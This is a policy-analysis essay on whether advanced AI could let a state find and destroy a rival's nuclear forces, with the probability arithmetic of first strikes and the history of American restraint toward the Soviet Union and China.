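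In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Stefanick argues that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. Russia and China keep theirs in seas near their own coasts, where their aircraft, ships and mines can threaten enemy forces searching for them. They can also install and maintain underwater sensors there much more easily than an enemy can. If the United States invented a better sensor for finding Chinese submarines, China could eventually use a similar one to find the American submarines hunting its own. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

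Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) offered a real but gradual improvement in detection. However, this result covers submarines that are hard to find now. Soviet submarines were often easier to find because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press say that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

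An earlier study, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), looked further ahead, to the 2050s, and warned more pessimistically that keeping missile submarines hidden might become impossible. Both forecasts could be right, since Stefanick's mainly covers the period before 2045. But if AI let one country do thirty years of research in five, the forecast for the 2050s might apply much sooner.

Missile-carrying trucks are a better target for AI, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study. AI could search them much faster and narrow down where the missiles might be. The defender can respond with tunnels, dummy vehicles and nets over roads. None of these requires advanced AI, so a huge lead in technology may give the attacker a much smaller advantage in finding the trucks.

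Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, gives a more general reason for doubt in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that, on Geist's argument, collecting more data may not reveal where a rival's weapons are, for two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, so the attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore. If that theory is wrong, more data may not help. Second, each new report has to fit with all the others, so the computation becomes harder as the attacker adds data. At some point, working out the true picture could take far longer than the attacker has, even with an enormous computer.

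Lin notes that this second result applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also take much less computation than an exact one. But approximations are more useful in ordinary battles, where finding 95% of the enemy's tanks is probably enough to win, than in disarming strikes, where missing 5% of the enemy's nuclear missiles may lead to catastrophe. Winter-Levy mentions Geist's view that some of these problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but isn't sure he would go that far himself.

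Geist also thinks AI will help the side that is hiding. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception to create a convincing but wrong picture. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own weapons and can test decoys against a simulated attack, whereas the attacker has to guess what the decoys look like. According to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, China's military already trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them.

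### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or only about 37%. A slightly better chance against each launcher would raise that probability a lot, and a larger arsenal would lower it a lot.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
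|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

In the previous section's bargaining example, a threat to attack was credible only if the leader was more than 97% sure of escaping retaliation. To be that sure against 100 launchers without missile defence, the leader would need each launcher's chance of surviving the attack to be below about 1 in 3,000. Against 10 launchers, that chance could be about 1 in 300.

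Missile defence relaxes this requirement less than one might expect. A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. If the attacker could intercept each of these with 90% probability, three would still get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 4%. For a 97% chance of stopping all 30, it would need to intercept each with 99.9% probability. According to pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96% of the warheads targeted, but the United States would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads.

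All these calculations assume that failures are independent. If they were, attacking every launcher twice would cut the chance of missing each one from 1% to 0.01%, and raise the chance of destroying all 100 from 37% to 99%. But a second attack doesn't help if the attacker has mistaken a decoy for a launcher, because both weapons will hit the decoy.

In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) explained why such shared errors matter. If every warhead has its own random error, an attack with 2,000 warheads gives 2,000 independent trials, and the result will be close to the average. If the same error affects every warhead, the attack provides "only a single trial". For example, an attacker might misjudge the winds over a missile field and miss every silo there in the same direction.

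For a given average failure rate, shared errors make complete success more likely. Suppose the attacker's 1% chance of missing each launcher comes entirely from a 1% chance that its whole method of finding launchers is wrong. Then it has a 99% chance of destroying all 100, compared with 37% if the misses were independent. In the remaining 1% of cases, all 100 survive. The average number of survivors is one either way, but failure is much worse when errors are shared.

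Buying more weapons doesn't remove this kind of risk. If there is a 5% chance that the rival has fooled the attacker's sensors, the chance of complete success can't exceed 95%, however good everything else is. The attacker can test its missiles separately, but it can't rehearse the whole strike against the real arsenal, so the most important probability is partly a guess about what the rival has hidden. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim without being able to check it.

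Allowing for this uncertainty can greatly change an estimate. In the early 1980s, simple calculations suggested that the Soviet Union could destroy nearly 90% of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders couldn't be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half. These figures are out of date because missiles have become far more accurate since then. But a modern attacker would still have to worry about mistakes that affect the whole strike.

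### How many surviving weapons are too many

Whether 30 surviving warheads would deter an attack depends partly on values. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that an attack is useless unless it is almost certain to succeed completely. In this view, if an attacker destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker, so it makes little difference which side has more left. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who go further and think even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, because a small probability of retaliation is frightening enough.

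The other view is *damage limitation*, which has long been American government policy. Its supporters think losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two, so it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons even if some survive. They also think an enemy who believes the United States could limit the damage will take American threats more seriously. Lieber and Press are sympathetic to this position. They say the ability to attack nuclear forces could deter wars and protect American allies, although it could also provoke arms races.

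A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) can show how much depends on this disagreement. Let *π* be the probability that a first strike succeeds completely, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. If waiting costs nothing, striking is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

In the previous section's example, the whole stake was worth 100, attacking meant a loss of 20, and retaliation meant a loss of 1,000. With a 90% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 133 to justify a strike, which is more than the entire stake. With a 37% chance, it would have to be worth more than 1,700. But if the loss of 1,000 represents twenty cities, and the strike would destroy enough weapons for the rival to hit only two, the attacker might count the loss from retaliation as 100. The prize would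 then have to be worth only 33 with a 90% chance of success, and the strike looks worthwhile.

Damage limitation appeals mostly when a war is already likely. If a rival is about to launch 600 warheads, reducing the number to 30 would save an enormous number of lives. But a leader deciding whether to disarm a rival in peacetime is comparing 30 warheads if they attack with none if they don't. So someone could reasonably want the ability to limit damage and still think it would be mad to start a war with it.

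Real leaders may also pay more attention to the worst outcome than to the average. Bunn and Tsipis thought anyone planning a first strike would ask about "the worst plausible outcome" as well as the expected one. Stanley Sienkiewicz of Harvard points out that analysts have to assume values for many unknowns before they can calculate anything, but political leaders can't necessarily rely on the same assumptions when considering whether to use nuclear weapons. Leaders may have other reasons not to attack, including moral ones.

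### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who also wrote the posts under the name pimpale, thinks the main obstacle has been cost. In a June 2026 article for AI Frontiers, he uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defending country loses the race even if it is several times richer. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defending country would win.

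In this situation, the country with the interceptors attacks first and wants to stop the retaliation. Pimpale imagines it building a large missile defence in space, along with satellites and underwater drones to find submarines. He thinks these systems rely mostly on known technology that has been too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers.

A large part of the cost of aerospace hardware is office work, so the tenfold cut in hardware costs that he forecasts for the mid-2030s doesn't depend on better robots. At the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, sales and legal work for another 21% or 22%. Components can be expensive for similar reasons. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few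 thousand.

These figures support a large cost reduction, but not obviously a tenfold one. If research and administration became free, the two companies would still have between 31% and 51% of their costs, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production. Pimpale expects some, since production also involves engineers and expensive components, and he thinks military hardware has more paperwork to automate than commercial hardware. But in his example the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could add decoys for much less.

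A much richer state might be willing to match its rival's spending. In his longer post, Pimpale argues that cheaper production could let a superpower buy about 100,000 space-based interceptors within its normal defence budget. It would need so many because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile shortly after launch. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area, and fewer of the faster Russian or Chinese ones. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but not if the rival launched most of its missiles.

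The plan for finding submarines is more doubtful. Pimpale cites research showing that radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, but Sanchez didn't find that space-based sensors would meaningfully improve detection. Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that following them would take underwater drones. Winter-Levy thinks this would require an enormous number of drones, and most current ones can't stay at sea for long.

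The leader would also have to decide whether to build these systems openly. A secret lead is of little use in bargaining, so a leader that built them in secret would have to fight, and a spy could expose the plan first. If the leader built them openly, the rival might see that it had no chance and give in without a war, which Pimpale thinks could avoid any loss of life. But building openly would also show the rival what to counter, and Pimpale concedes that the ability to retaliate is usually easier to maintain than a defence against it. He argues, though, that the leader's better AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next one.

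### Which rivals are most exposed

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will mainly give countries time. A country that is safe from attack for now can use that time to improve its AI and find new ways to protect its weapons, which may keep it safe for longer. A country with little ability to develop or use AI can't do much with it. By this reasoning, the size of a country's arsenal may eventually matter less than the quality of its computer industry.

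According to the essay, the United States probably couldn't disarm China, even after winning the race to human-level AI. China has only about 600 warheads by the essay's estimate, far fewer than Russia. But its own AI industry could help it automate its factories, protect its weapons and develop new ones. As long as the United States remained unsure whether a strike would work, China could keep making these improvements.

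Russia has many more warheads and a more varied arsenal, but according to the essay it has almost no chance of competing in AI. If the United States and China automated their industries and grew explosively, Russia would have little influence left apart from its nuclear weapons. The United States might then be able to wait for Russia to collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, instead of attacking. The essay's prediction would change if China gave Russia advanced AI.

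Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are easier to disarm because they have fewer weapons and usually fewer ways of delivering them. Many also depend on larger countries for trade or supplies. Lieber and Press likewise expect weaker nuclear powers to have the most trouble keeping their weapons safe from attack. But alliances complicate the ranking. If China attacked the United States, for example, it would also have to worry about British and French weapons.

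North Korea casts doubt on the idea that economic decline will eventually disarm a nuclear power. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, yet they have very little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes. He also notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. These examples suggest that a rival can resist economic pressure for a long time if its weapons still work. Neither example covers a case in which the richer country's technology made those weapons useless.

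A leading state could also try to weaken a rival gradually, without doing anything that seemed worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which it uses AI-written propaganda and deniable attacks on industry while making one demand at a time. But it would be very hard to predict which demand would finally provoke a nuclear response. A government might accept great economic damage and then react violently to a small humiliation. According to the essay, governments would also use their own AI advisers to resist manipulation, which again favours rivals with good AI.

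### Whether the rival can adapt in time

Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and the sceptics is about speed. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether the leader can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it can, those countries' weapons may be vulnerable for a time. Stefanick and Sanchez expect submarines to remain safe for decades, but a sudden acceleration in research could make such forecasts unreliable.

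Some adaptations are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI discovered a serious weakness in such a submarine, there might be no quick way to fix it. Nets, decoys and new patrol routes take much less time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also point out that the technologies that could expose nuclear forces might help protect them, for example through better deception and communications.

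Countries don't always respond as quickly as they could. The Soviet Union was somewhat slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them, which helped the United States track them from the 1960s to the 1980s. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike. A country that adapts hastily, such as by driving its missile trucks faster or letting junior officers order a launch, also becomes more likely to have an accident, even though it is harder to disarm.

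The leader also faces delays. Testing and training would probably take longer than usual, because a mistake could destroy its cities. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, would take three years to build, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate optimistic. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years before it could disarm a nuclear rival.

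Rivals might not notice if the United States used better AI to analyse the satellite images and signals it already collects, but they would notice if it put tens of thousands of interceptors into space or filled the oceans with sensors. A sudden leap in AI might therefore make the leader secretly able to find most of a rival's weapons several years before it had defences against the ones it missed. It could strike during that time and trust an untested system to find everything, or it could build the defences and give the rival a reason to hide its weapons better. China could probably do a lot to respond in two to five years. A country without capable AI of its own might only be able to build more missiles, which would become less cost-effective each year.

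## What did the United States do when it held a large nuclear lead?

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It offered to give them up under a treaty that would have stopped anyone else from building them. When the Soviet Union refused, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or threaten to attack if it continued its bomb programme. The American advantage in those years was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests.

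### What the bombs could do

The American stockpile grew slowly at first. The American figures below are declassified official counts, and the Soviet figures are later estimates.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The air force could not have used even this many bombs at short notice. In mid-1948 it kept them in pieces, a team needed about two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

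Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that American planners saw the atomic bomb as a stronger version of the bombing of Germany and Japan, whose purpose was to wreck the enemy's war industry. They didn't yet think of it mainly as a way to deter war. Pincher, a set of draft plans from 1946, called for bombers based in Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet transport, oil and arms factories while the United States mobilised for an invasion that the planners hoped to avoid. Broiler, the 1947 plan, kept the early atomic attack but assumed smaller forces. In drafting Crankshaft in 1948, planners considered killing large numbers of Soviet people to break the population's will, but decided that they didn't understand well enough how the killing would affect it.

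In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, received the Harmon Report, a study of what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. The attack required 133 bombs, more than twice the stockpile at the end of 1948. The report concluded that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and might unite the Soviet people behind their government. It still favoured using the bombs early if war came, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly.

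The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe during the bombing. Under the first plans, American troops would have left the continent. By 1948 the planners hoped American and British forces could retreat slowly and stop the Soviets at the Rhine, which would still have meant losing most of Germany.

The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs yet, so a disarming strike in the modern sense was impossible. The United States could only have tried to stop the programme that was building them, and American intelligence knew little about where the programme's laboratories and reactors were. To be sure of ending the programme by force, the United States would probably have had to defeat the Soviet Union.

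### The offer to give up the bomb

The American government tried a treaty first. In January 1946 it set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy on atomic energy. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did the technical work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote most of their report.

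The *Acheson–Lilienthal Report* argued that inspections alone probably wouldn't work, because a country with its own uranium mines and reactors would always be close to having a weapon, even if it had built them for electricity. It proposed that an international agency own all the dangerous material, from the mine onwards, and release small amounts for peaceful uses. This would make cheating easier to recognise, since inspectors who found a country running its own uranium mine would know it was breaking the rules, whatever the mine was for. Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge and eventually give up its bombs.

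President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council shouldn't be able to veto these punishments. Acheson and Lilienthal disagreed with these changes. In Baruch's version, the United States would also keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the control system was working.

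Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American, before working out inspections. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and industry to foreigners while the United States was still armed, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether a Soviet programme existed.

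The Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have learned where Soviet industry was at a time when American bomber crews lacked good maps of it. Coe and Vaynman think this problem makes arms control rare. The United States and its allies could outvote the Soviet Union at the United Nations, so the Americans could have imposed punishments if the Soviets had no veto over them. Even if the plan had worked perfectly, American scientists would have known how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists might not have, so the Americans could have rearmed first if the treaty collapsed.

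The Soviet Union might have rejected fairer terms too. Two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a special committee to build a bomb, and he probably wanted one whatever the Americans offered. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Within a week, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the vote had no effect, and by the end of 1947 nobody was seriously pursuing the plan.

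Some historians doubt that the offer was sincere. But unlike most proposals for a superior state to disarm its rivals, it would have required the United States to give up its own weapons too. The offer included no penalty for refusing it.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that a world with several nuclear powers would eventually destroy itself, and that only international control of the means of war could prevent this. He argued that while the United States alone had the bomb, it should lead an alliance that told the Soviet Union to accept such control or face war.

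Bertrand Russell made more than a dozen public statements on preventive war against the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1948. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found no call for an unconditional attack among them, though people have often said that Russell simply wanted to bomb Moscow. Perkins distinguished support for an unconditional attack from the view that the West should attack if the Soviet Union rejected an ultimatum, and divided the latter view by whether the Soviet Union would probably accept or reject the ultimatum. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly argued that the West should issue an ultimatum and that the Soviet government would probably give in. If it didn't, he thought, a war fought in the next year or two might be short, since only one side would have atomic bombs.

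Russell was proposing coerced disarmament. The philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that an ultimatum demanding the end of Soviet sovereignty was hardly different from a declaration of war. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist. This is a fair account of what Russell meant, but it leaves the commitment problem unsolved, because Stalin would have had only the alliance's word that it would take nothing more.

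Russell's confidence didn't last. In early December 1947 he told a London audience that he was inclined to think Russia would agree, but nine days earlier he had written to Einstein that frightening Russia offered only a slender hope of peace. After communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, he wrote that he had no opinion on whether the threat would work. In May he told Walter Marseille, in a private letter, that communism had to be wiped out and that "I do not think the Russians will yield without war". Perkins believes this was the only time Russell took that position.

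In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. He clearly preferred the first. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Perkins points out that Russell was answering a question about Britain's chances in another war, and that his actual advice was to strengthen Western defences. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* also concludes that he intended his threat to prevent a war. Both blame some of the confusion on Russell, who later described his views inaccurately. In his autobiography, for example, he dated the ultimatum to 1948 and didn't mention that he had been proposing it since 1945.

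It matters whether someone expects a threat to work, but Russell himself said in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called. His policy therefore depended on his guess about how Stalin would respond. He had little evidence for that guess and changed his mind about it within months. He also couldn't have known that the Americans had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, when he was most confident.

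### Others who wanted to use the monopoly

Writers on this period usually mention Winston Churchill and the mathematician John von Neumann alongside Russell. Churchill, who was out of office from 1945 to 1951, said publicly in 1948 that the best way to avoid a war was for the West to press the Soviet Union for a settlement before it got the bomb. The American ambassador in London reported in April 1948 that Churchill privately wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities destroyed.

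That was an ultimatum like Russell's, but with a different demand. The evidence that Churchill wanted a surprise attack is much weaker. It is mainly an FBI memo about what an American senator said Churchill had told him in 1947. After he became prime minister again, Churchill spent much of his time trying to arrange a summit with the Soviet leaders.

Von Neumann's famous remark "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" comes from a Life magazine article published in February 1957, just after his death. The article dates the remark to 1950, which would be after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. The remark fits what his colleagues knew of his politics, but he left no document setting out the case. It proposes bombing without an ultimatum, so if he meant it seriously, he held a view that Russell never did.

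Some of the most developed arguments for striking first came from the American military. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, reasoned that most bombers in an atomic attack would get through, so the only real defence was to destroy them before they took off. He thought an enemy that built such a force had already committed an act of war. According to Gentile, this idea reached Truman through an official board that studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. At the end of 1947, the board recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike first. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman the report with that recommendation in brackets and told him the decision was political.

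Anderson's argument could also have justified a Soviet attack on American air bases. If building bombers that could reach the other side was an act of war, the United States had committed it first.

### How the government rejected preventive war

Truman didn't adopt the change. He later wrote that it was foolish to think war could stop war, and that war prevents nothing except peace. Perkins describes Broiler and a later plan called Trojan as secret plans for a surprise attack, but Gentile concludes that preventive war never became official policy. Planners generally expected a war to begin because the Soviets had misjudged a crisis. But they also thought that whoever bombed first would have a great advantage, so a plan for fighting the war could also have been used to start it.

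The most careful official rejection of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union is in *NSC-68*, a secret policy paper that a group under Paul Nitze of the State Department finished in April 1950, eight months after the first Soviet test. *NSC-68* argues first that an atomic attack would do great damage but probably wouldn't make the Soviet government give in. Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the countries the United States was trying to protect. The paper adds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Even a victory would leave the United States with little support for the peace it wanted to build.

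*NSC-68* allowed pre-emption but not preventive war. If a Soviet attack was clearly coming, American forces were to strike before it arrived if possible. *NSC-68* also called for a huge military build-up, and Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, identify it as one of the earliest statements of the idea that the United States needed atomic superiority. So the government rejected a war to preserve its lead but decided to spend heavily to preserve it.

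The Korean War began two months later, and public talk of preventive war peaked. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. Truman told the country in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. In a Gallup poll that July, 14% of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union immediately.

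Truman was sometimes less restrained in private. In January 1952, frustrated by the stalled peace talks in Korea, he wrote in his journal that the right approach would be a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow. He listed the Soviet and Chinese cities that all-out war would eliminate, but he never sent the ultimatum.

President Eisenhower considered preventive war again when the United States had far more bombs. In a 1953 letter to Dulles, he worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever and wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. That year Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, and added that he wasn't joking.

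In August he told reporters that he wouldn't even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. By the end of the year he had approved a policy paper stating that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". Someone who knew only about the press conference would think the matter had been more settled than it was. Predicting what a superior state will do from its leaders' public promises is difficult for the same reason.

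### Whether to destroy China's programme

In the early 1960s the United States had another chance to stop a rival from getting its first bomb, this time under much better military conditions. It had more than 20,000 warheads and China had none. Its satellites and spy planes could photograph Chinese plants that it could not have seen in the 1940s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified documents that President Kennedy and his advisers went well beyond discussing an attack.

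Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the decade. One of his officials remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept an American attack on it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that countries became more restrained once they had the bomb. Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with a general from Taiwan, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get so far inland.

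The Joint Chiefs had looked at the options that April, from propaganda to a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who usually favored bombing, signed a memo calling open force unrealistic. The aim at that point was to make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, and LeMay warned in the memo that China might then break it. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for destroying the plants with conventional bombs. The plan required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

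Robert Johnson, a State Department official, then wrote the first thorough analysis. He thought that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would know it. An attack on China's nuclear facilities would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would rebuild them underground with better air defences. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States also might not know about all the targets.

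The last worry was justified. American intelligence assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and concentrated on a suspected reactor at Baotou. Johnson described the uranium plant at Lanzhou as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had started producing bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, three months before he finished his study. He thought saboteurs from Taiwan might be able to destroy Baotou, but China could still have tested its bomb on schedule if they had.

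George Rathjens, an official at the American arms control agency, thought Johnson understated the threat. He argued that China might one day be able to destroy two or three of the largest American cities, and that the United States would lose far more from such an attack than China would from a similar one. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to the possibility that India and Japan would respond to a Chinese bomb by building their own. India did eventually build one, so this part of the objection was reasonable.

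On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to accept a Chinese nuclear test rather than launch an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants. They left open the possibility of attacking the plants if war broke out for some other reason, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think the approaching election may have influenced Johnson, who was campaigning as the candidate of peace, but they can't tell how much.

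Robert Johnson's forecast of Chinese behaviour proved much more accurate than Kennedy's. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and didn't start attacking its neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. A different Chinese leadership might have behaved worse, but Johnson's case depended on the United States remaining strong enough to deter Mao, not on trusting him.

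### The calculation of 2006

By the mid-1960s, according to Lieber and Press (2016), neither superpower could have disarmed the other, because each had too many weapons, on too many kinds of launcher, for the inaccurate missiles of the time to destroy. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) wrote that the United States was about to escape this stalemate, and used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that it could conceivably destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. American weapons had improved, Russia's forces had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and China was modernising very slowly.

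Models of this kind assign warheads to each target, then use the warheads' accuracy, power and reliability to calculate how many targets would survive. Bunn and Tsipis's warning about shared errors applies to these models too. The strike modeled in 2006 also had to come as a surprise, while most Russian submarines were in port. An early response, *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), granted that the argument looked convincing at first, but stressed that the strike had to destroy every Russian strategic launcher. Other critics asked what political dispute could be worth even a small risk of retaliation.

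Later estimates have been less favourable to the attacker. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimates that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack, mainly because nobody can reliably find submarines and other moving targets. The forces had changed since 2006, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the original calculation was wrong.

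If the United States did have a first-strike capability in 2006, it did not try to disarm anyone. As Preble and Ruiz note, Lieber and Press acknowledged that a rival who feared such a strike might act rashly. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because American leaders may never have believed they had the capability, and few of them wanted to fight Russia at the time.

### Why it didn't strike

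In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester examines why the United States didn't exploit its monopoly in the 1940s. In *War for Peace* (1990), the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel trace the idea of preventive war through 1955. The longer period is more useful for testing explanations of American restraint because the country's nuclear advantage changed so much over those years.

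A shortage of bombs explains much of the United States' restraint in the first three years, when the Soviet Union had none. With 9 or 13 bombs, the United States could have destroyed several cities but not the Soviet Union's ability to fight. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, since by 1954 the United States had more than 1,700 bombs. But by then the Soviet Union had about 150, and although it would have had trouble reaching America with them, it could easily have retaliated against Western Europe.

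Throughout this period, the Soviet army could have punished an American attack, even without nuclear weapons, by striking America's allies in Western Europe. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that preventive-war thinking was quite common among serious people in the early atomic age, but that the American government felt too weak in 1950 and 1951 to risk a showdown and wanted to build up its forces first. On his account, American caution came at least as much from fear of losing a war as from dislike of starting one.

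The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, instead concludes that the most important reason was probably Americans' strong moral aversion to starting wars. Public statements are weak evidence for this, because politicians often claim moral reasons for not doing things they couldn't have done anyway. *NSC-68* is better evidence because it was secret and so wasn't written to impress voters, yet it still included the moral objection, although after the military one. The aversion was clearly to starting a war rather than to killing civilians, since the United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945.

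Morality plays a smaller part in the documents on China. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, seem to have been quite willing to attack if they could find a practical way. Robert Johnson mentioned that critics would accuse the United States of aggression and racism, but he treated this as a political drawback. Moral objections may still have had an effect, because leaders who felt no scruples themselves had to consider allies and voters who did.

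Americans also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Leaders who believed they had several more years had less reason to consider war urgently. But others had warned that the Soviet bomb was coming. Even after the surprise of 1949, when calls for preventive war grew louder, Truman and Eisenhower refused to start one.

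The military explanation fits the Soviet cases best. No American president could have expected to disarm the Soviet Union quickly and without heavy losses to the United States and its allies. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what the same government would have done with a lead that made this possible. China in 1964 is a closer test because it could do much less to retaliate. The United States decided against an attack that would have brought it fairly small losses but delayed China's nuclear program by only a few years.

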